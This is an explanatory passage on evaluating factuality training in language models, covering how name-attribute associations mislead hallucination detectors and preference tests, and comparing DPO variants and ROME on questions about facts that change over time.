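The two-passage test does not work for answers written from memory, because there is no passage to alter. Besides recalling the fact or detecting the edit, the model may base its preference on an association, such as the link between a surname and a country.

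In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied such associations using profiles of 20,000 fictional people. They trained small language models on half of the profiles and controlled how often a surname determined an attribute such as birth city. When surnames carried no information, some methods detected the models' hallucinations well. When the surname determined the attribute 90 percent of the time, most methods failed, including confidence measures and classifiers that use the models' internal states.

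They also trained models to reply "I don't know" about people they had never seen. As the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger, the models gave this reply less often and also became worse at recalling facts about people they had seen. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

Large commercial models behaved similarly on real questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident, and repeated the same answer more often, when the names in the question and answer frequently appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is weaker evidence, because models may also have learned more true facts about names that often appear together.

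Associations can therefore make factuality training look more successful than it is. Suppose a correct text says that Anna Petrov was born in Moscow, and the edited version says Leeds. A model can prefer Moscow because of her surname, without knowing anything about her. Pairs in which the association favors the false version avoid this problem. If another Petrov was born in Leeds and the false version says Moscow, a model that prefers Leeds is more likely to be recalling the fact.

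Researchers can also ask the model each question many times before training, to separate the facts it already knows from those it doesn't. Training can help a model state facts it already knows. But if the model also gets better at ranking claims about people it knew nothing about and who were not in the training data, the improvement probably comes from associations or traces of the edit.

Facts that change over time allow a test similar to the two-passage one. Changing the period in the question changes the right answer, so a model that always prefers the same answer cannot get both versions right. Yamamoto and Kawahara's data include such questions. The table shows accuracy in percent when the question named a period.

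| Training | New fact | Old fact |
|---|---|---|
| Text about the facts only | 90.5 | 78.2 |
| Then ordinary DPO | 60.8 | 82.3 |
| Or style-debiased DPO | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| ROME, on a different model | 100.0 | 2.4 |

ROME writes a new fact directly into a model's weights, and the edited model almost always fails when the question asks about the earlier period. This is what a fixed preference looks like, although ROME's scores come from a different study with a different procedure. The model trained with style-debiased DPO usually gives the answer that fits the period. Its training covered both the old and the new facts, so this shows that it can recall what it learned and match it to the question, but not that the training would make it more accurate about facts outside the training data.
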